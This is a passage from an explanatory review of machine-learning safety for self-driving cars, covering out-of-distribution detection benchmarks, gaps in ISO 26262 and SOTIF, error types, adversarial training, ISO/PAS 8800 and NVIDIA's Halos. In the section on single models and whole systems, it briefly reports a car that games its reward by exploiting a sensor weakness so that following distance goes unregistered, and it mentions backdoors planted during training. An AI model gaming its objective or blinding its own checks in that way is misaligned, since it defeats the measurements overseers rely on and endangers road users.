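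The method is also slow. Training required 800 passes through the data and a lot of memory, and scoring a set of test images took 76.3 seconds, compared with 9.3 for the baseline. A faster version uses only the main output stage, but on CIFAR-100 it scored 79.30, just below the CSI ensemble. This trade-off between speed and accuracy is a problem for a car, which has to react in a fraction of a second.

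### Outliers that resemble normal inputs

Zhang and colleagues did not test either of Mohseni's OOD methods, so their study has no independent scores for them. Results for similar methods were mixed, and no detector did best in every test. Special training helped on small datasets such as CIFAR-10, but on the full ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, the best results came from methods that leave the trained network unchanged and only change how they compute the score.

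Zhang and colleagues also found that training on outliers helps mainly when the test outliers resemble the training outliers. *AOE* (2026), a newer paper on training with outliers, gives an example. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, it lists an AUROC for outlier exposure of 99.89 on pictures from Tiny ImageNet, which closely resemble the training outliers, and 76.70 on pictures from CIFAR-10, a gap that an average would hide.

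Recent work has found problems with the tests used to evaluate detectors. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found a re-encoded copy of an ImageNet picture among the images that a popular benchmark labels as "far" from ImageNet. The same study compared detectors across 17 image domains, and the one with the best average failed badly on ImageNet. *ICONIC-444* (2026) raises the concern that large pretrained models may have been trained on images like the supposed outliers, which would inflate their scores.

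An outlier can also be hard to detect because it looks unlike the part of the image that the model relies on. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes a classifier of reddish skin lesions, tested on photographs with ink marks. One common detector had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink. Most of the 40 methods in the study did significantly worse when the foreign object didn't resemble the region of interest. This suggests that testing a driving system's detector on odd-looking cars and signs could overstate how well it detects other unfamiliar objects.

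*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) raises the more basic objection that most detectors don't measure whether an input is out-of-distribution. They measure either how uncertain a network is or how far the input lies from the training data in the network's internal representation. A blurred photograph of a dog, for example, may leave a dog classifier uncertain even though it still shows a dog. Zhang and colleagues had already found a similar problem on ImageNet, where most detectors' scores fell by more than ten points when they added corrupted and restyled pictures of familiar objects to the normal images. In a car, such a detector might raise false alarms whenever it rained.

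Look-alikes remain the hardest case. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a test from mistakes in ImageNet. They reviewed images that an earlier relabelling project could not place in any of the thousand categories, and kept 655 that clearly show something else. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. The researchers set each detector to accept 95% of normal images and counted how many outliers it also accepted. With the best of 21 detectors for each test, one strong model still accepted 1.2% of outliers in an easy set of plant pictures, 16.9% in a respected recent benchmark and 65.0% in the new images. No combination of model and detector got below 51% on the new images.

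These images had already fooled people once, so the test is deliberately harsh. Some misses may also be acceptable. *XOOD* notes that CIFAR-10 contains trucks and dogs while CIFAR-100 contains pickup trucks and wolves, and argues that a detector that rejected all the pickup trucks and wolves would limit a model's ability to generalise. That is reasonable for a model that only has to brake for a large animal, but less so for one that reads road signs, where a small difference in appearance can reverse the meaning.

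*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports far fewer missed outliers from a method that compares parts of objects, such as a bird's legs or plumage, instead of whole images. Rozumnyi and colleagues got their best results by having a language model list likely look-alikes for every category, then checking whether an image matched one of those names better than any normal category. With that list, the best model still accepted about 51% of the outliers. When they gave it the outliers' true names, it accepted 6.0%. The model's internal representation was good enough to separate nearly all the images when the outliers were known in advance. Mohseni's 2021 method tries to do without that knowledge.

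## Mapping machine learning techniques to engineering safety

A detector that misses half of the look-alike outliers may still be worth putting in a car if other measures catch most of what it misses. To judge that, an engineer has to know which risks each technique reduces. Mohseni and colleagues began matching techniques to risks in their December 2019 paper on autonomous vehicles, and the *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* extends this approach to about 300 papers.

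Few car researchers were publishing on the problem at the time. For *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021) searched publications from 2015 to 2020. At one major conference on intelligent vehicles, they found many papers that used machine learning but none about the safety of systems that contain it. At another, they found only a couple of papers on safety.

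### Five gaps in the standards

The 2019 paper lists five places where the car safety standards ISO 26262 and SOTIF don't fit learned models:

- Specification: engineers normally write down what a component must do before they build it. Nobody can fully define what a pedestrian looks like, so training images stand in for the definition, and the network may learn something its designers didn't intend.
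- Transparency: inspectors can't trace requirements through a network's weights.
- Verification: testers of ordinary code can check that every statement and branch has run. Proving that a deep network is correct is NP-hard, which in practice means that exact proofs become unmanageable for large networks.
- Robustness: SOTIF asks developers to improve a model's performance, but a trained model always makes some errors, and it often makes more on the road than in tests.
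- Run-time monitoring: ordinary monitors use fixed rules to catch a crashed program or a failed sensor. A wrong prediction breaks no such rule, and the model may be very confident in it.

Mohseni and colleagues cite an estimate that about 40% of software safety methods do not apply to machine learning. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) produced the estimate by assessing the standard's 75 software techniques. Some work unchanged, such as fault injection, where testers deliberately break connections in a network. Others need adapting, such as step-by-step code review. The rest make no sense for a trained model, such as the rule against reusing variable names.

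The 40% refers only to the 34 techniques for single software units, so it amounts to about 14 techniques, or less than a fifth of the 75. Salay and colleagues assumed that programmers would still write the architecture that connects the units, so the other 41 techniques would apply as before. That assumption fails for PilotNet, a single network with no separate units to connect. Salay and colleagues advised that the standard should not encourage such end-to-end designs.

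### Four strategies from older engineering

Mohseni and colleagues organised possible remedies with four strategies from Varshney (2016), who, in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, took them from earlier work by Möller and Hansson on engineering in general:

- Inherently safe design removes the hazard, for example by keeping hydrogen out of an airship.
- Safety reserves add spare capacity, such as a beam that can carry more than its expected load.
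- Safe fail keeps a system safe when it stops working, as an electrical fuse does.
- Procedural safeguards work outside the core design, through audits, training and posted warnings.

The 2019 paper concentrates on two strategies, safe fail and safety margins. Safe fail covers error detectors, including the saliency-map predictor and the reject classes. Safety margins, Varshney's term for additive reserves, covers techniques for making models robust, such as a drone-mounted object detector, co-developed by Wang, that learns to ignore changes in weather, altitude and camera angle. Mohseni and colleagues thought that inherently safe AI was still far off, and left procedural safeguards mostly to future work.

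The term "safety margin" is an awkward fit. A bridge's margin is spare strength, so more is better. The 2019 paper defines the margin as the difference between a model's performance in training and on the road, which developers want to shrink. Varshney has a more exact version. Let *θ* stand for whatever the designers don't know about the conditions of use, *R*(*h*, *θ*) for the risk of model *h* under those conditions, and *R*\*(*θ*) for the lowest risk that any model could achieve if *θ* were known. The designers then look for the model that minimises

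max over *θ* of [*R*(*h*, *θ*) − *R*\*(*θ*)]

This limits how badly the model can perform in the worst case. Common robustness techniques, such as training on artificially altered images, may improve results without guaranteeing such a limit.

### Definitions and types of error

The taxonomy covers machine learning in general and distinguishes three terms that researchers often use interchangeably. Safety is a property of a whole system and means a low risk of harm from malfunctioning components. Dependability is a property of a single model and means low prediction error in use. Security applies to both and means protection against people who intend harm.

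Mohseni and colleagues divide prediction errors into three types. Generalization error is the chance that a model *h* gives the wrong label for a random example from the distribution *D* that its data comes from:

*R*(*h*) = Pr[*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from *D*

Here *x* is the input and *y* the correct label. Nobody knows *D* exactly, so developers estimate the error on test examples kept out of training. A model that gets 30 out of 1,000 wrong has an estimated error of 3%.

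Distributional error is the increase in that error when the data in use differs from the training data. One cause is covariate shift, where the inputs change but the correct label for any given input does not. If *S* marks the training data and *T* the data in use, the condition is

*p*_S(*x*) ≠ *p*_T(*x*), while *p*_S(*y* | *x*) = *p*_T(*y* | *x*)

Snow, for example, changes how a street looks, but a person standing in the street is still a pedestrian. In label shift, the categories become more or less common while each still looks the same. The taxonomy's example is a pneumonia model trained on summer X-rays and then used in winter, when more patients have the disease.

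The taxonomy also counts OOD inputs as a source of distributional error, although they need a different remedy. Better training can lead the model to the right answer in snow, but an outlier belongs to none of the model's categories, so the model can only withhold a prediction.

Adversarial error comes from small changes that someone makes to an input to fool the model. A common defence is adversarial training, which minimises the average of

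(1 − *λ*)*L*_c + *λL*_a

*L*_c is the usual loss on the original image, and *L*_a is the largest loss that an attacker could cause with any change up to a fixed size. The weight *λ* sets how much the second term counts. Finding the worst change for each image takes a lot of extra computing, and the defence may not work against changes outside the chosen limit.

### What changed after 2019

In 2019, Mohseni and colleagues treated adversarial attacks as a security problem and discussed them only at the end. The taxonomy still classes the attacker as a security threat, but it makes adversarial error one of its three main types and covers defences at length. This is a sensible compromise, since an engineer who wants a reliable model has to deal with the weakness regardless of who exploits it, but it makes the distinction between dependability and security less clear.

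The new table has 26 rows of techniques under three strategies, up from eight rows in 2019. It renames "safe fail" to "run-time error detection" and "safety margin" to "enhancing performance and robustness". The new paper reviews inherently safe design in full but still describes it as an open problem. The table still excludes procedural safeguards.

The taxonomy oddly lists explanations such as saliency maps and LIME under inherently safe design, where Varshney's approach was to use models that people can understand directly. A follow-up paper on the same four strategies, *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), rules out explanations added afterwards because they are not the rule the model actually uses. By that standard, saliency maps fit better with the techniques for improving performance, which is what designers mainly use them for.

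### Checking a pedestrian detector

Mohseni and colleagues offer the taxonomy as a checklist to see whether a design relies too heavily on one kind of protection. Suppose a supplier is building a pedestrian detector for automatic emergency braking. The team has trained it on summer daytime footage from city streets, and it does well on held-out frames from the same drives. The table shows how the team might use the taxonomy.

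| Strategy | Main techniques | Possible steps for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Explanations, specification, formal verification and testing | Define the roads, light and weather it must handle; check what it responds to; search for failures in simulation |
| Enhancing performance and robustness | Network design, training methods, data selection and augmentation | Add night and winter footage; label the frames it finds hardest; train on altered images |
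| Run-time error detection | Uncertainty estimates, OOD detection, adversarial detection | Calibrate its confidence; flag unfamiliar scenes; test it against printed patterns meant to fool it |

The team would soon notice that it has no footage shot in darkness or snow. Saliency maps might show that the network responds to the stripes of a crossing, which could make it miss people who cross elsewhere. The team could write partial rules even without a full definition of a pedestrian. For example, Salay and colleagues suggest that a system could discard any "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall. The team might learn from the last row that nothing on board would warn of a failure.

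Some fixes would take a lot of computation. According to the 2019 paper, one method of estimating uncertainty needed 128 passes through PilotNet for each estimate, and a braking system must respond quickly.

Other problems would be easy to overlook because they arise from how the detector and the braking software work together, and the taxonomy covers only the detector. Suppose the braking software waits until the detector has found a pedestrian in ten consecutive frames (half a second of video), so that the car doesn't brake for shadows. If the detector finds the person in 97% of frames and its misses are independent, the chance of ten detections in a row is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. The car would start braking late roughly one time in four, and at 50 km/h it travels about seven metres in half a second.

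The error formula also gives every mistake the same weight. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist counts the same as mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow, although the car would probably brake for a cyclist. Varshney's definition of safety includes the severity of harm for this reason. Even with every row of the table filled in, the team wouldn't know how many missed pedestrians are acceptable, or whether they have reached that level.

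### Recommendations

Mohseni and colleagues end the taxonomy by advising developers to analyze hazards thoroughly and then limit what the model may do. The supplier could restrict the braking system to daylight and dry roads until the supplier has better data. This is probably their most dependable recommendation, because it doesn't require the model to improve. The car would still need a reliable way to tell when it has left those conditions.

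They also recommend combining different strategies, since no technique removes all errors. If two pedestrian detectors each miss one person in 100 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same person once in 10,000 cases. If both learned from the same daytime footage, they may fail together at night, and the second would add little. The techniques can also work against each other. The taxonomy cites work in which training that helped a model handle one kind of change in the data made it worse at handling another. A team therefore has to test the combination as well as each technique.

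Another recommendation is to build safety checks into the software platforms that companies use to develop, release and monitor models. That could stop a team from skipping a check under deadline pressure.

Finally, Mohseni and colleagues warn that drivers who trust a system too much may misuse it, and suggest that explanations could help prevent this. The 2019 paper proposes showing drivers the system's uncertainty about surrounding vehicles in real time. Such a display would need testing with drivers, because explanations in the fake-news study did not bring people's trust closer to the real accuracy of that study's system.

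### Single models and whole systems

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety (the taxonomy's "external safety"). Robustness and monitoring overlap heavily with the taxonomy, but Hendrycks and colleagues also want monitoring to find capabilities that the developers didn't know about and "backdoors", which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training.

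Alignment, or whether a system pursues the goals people have, is mostly missing from the taxonomy. It can fail even when the system does exactly what its training rewarded. Salay and colleagues describe a car that loses points for driving too close to others and learns to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they can't register the distance. The taxonomy mentions the gap between what designers want and what a model learns, but its error measures rely on the labels being correct, so they wouldn't reveal a badly chosen goal.

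Systemic safety is also outside the taxonomy's scope. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term for risks in the wider setting, such as cyberattacks and poor institutional decisions, and for ways machine learning could reduce them. Despite its name, it has little to do with how a car's components interact.

Mohseni and colleagues covered single models because a safe system needs dependable components, and they saw little connection between research on such models and established safety engineering. That scope is reasonable, but many hazards don't belong to any one component. Salay and colleagues point out that drivers who rely on automation can lose the skill they need to take over, which is dangerous even if nothing malfunctions and nobody misuses the car. A more accurate model might make this worse by giving drivers less practice.

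The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) supports the objection, calling for a shift away from "focusing on algorithmic performance in isolation". George Pappas, who chaired the study, says in the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings* that machine learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97% accuracy, while safety-critical systems should fail about once in a billion times. An error rate of 3% is 30 million times higher. The two rates may not measure the same kind of failure, since a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame can find them in the next, but that again depends on the rest of the system.

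### Standards and practice since 2024

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, is aimed at the gaps that Mohseni and colleagues described. ISO (2024) published it in December 2024 to complement ISO 26262 and SOTIF. It covers inadequate outputs as well as design errors and hardware faults, and considers their effects on the whole vehicle. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), developers must check the quality and coverage of their data and monitor the AI while it runs. The specification's overlap with the taxonomy doesn't show that one influenced the other, because both build on the same standards. The AutoSens conference biography *Mark Costin* names Costin, a safety engineer at NVIDIA, as the US lead in the group that wrote the specification.

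ISO says that ISO/PAS 8800 does not go into the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, so engineers still need surveys like the taxonomy to choose techniques. ISO/PAS 8800 also assumes that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole car into measurable targets for the AI component. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), this assumption doesn't hold for cars that drive themselves in limited conditions and expect the driver to take over on request. The supplier of the pedestrian detector would likewise have to work out how many misses are too many. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) finds that ISO/PAS 8800 gives the most comprehensive guidance on machine learning risks of the standards it compares, but that even together the standards don't fully cover the weaknesses of deep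 networks.

NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* describes Halos, the company's safety programme announced in March 2025. Halos combines hardware, software and a laboratory that inspects partners' systems against standards including ISO/PAS 8800. Its driving software uses several different methods for each major function, much as the taxonomy recommends. NVIDIA is also studying how to predict which anomalies are dangerous and which a car can ignore, a distinction that an ordinary OOD score doesn't make.

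The same report promotes end-to-end driving, the approach that Salay and colleagues advised against in 2017. NVIDIA argues that a single model avoids overcomplicated software and handles real traffic better. But a single model gives inspectors fewer separate parts to check, so testing the whole system becomes more important.

Alpamayo 2 Super, an open driving model from NVIDIA with 34 billion parameters, shows how much the choice of test matters. In tests on recorded drives, which compare the model's planned path with the human driver's, its average error was 0.911 metres, barely better than a smaller predecessor's 0.916. NVIDIA then tested it in simulation on 913 reconstructed scenes, where each action affects the next camera images. It scored 1.50 against the predecessor's 1.37, although the margins of error overlap. The simulation also exposed collisions that the recorded tests had missed.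 The usual estimate of generalization error has the same limitation as the recorded tests, because it relies on a fixed set of examples, while a moving car's steering helps determine its next input.

Alpamayo also writes out a reason, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, for each path it plans, and NVIDIA uses these reasoning traces in Halos safety checks. The traces are easier to read than saliency maps. But NVIDIA scores them by comparing them with reference labels, much as Mohseni compared saliency maps with human annotations, so a high score doesn't show that a trace is faithful to how the model chose the path.
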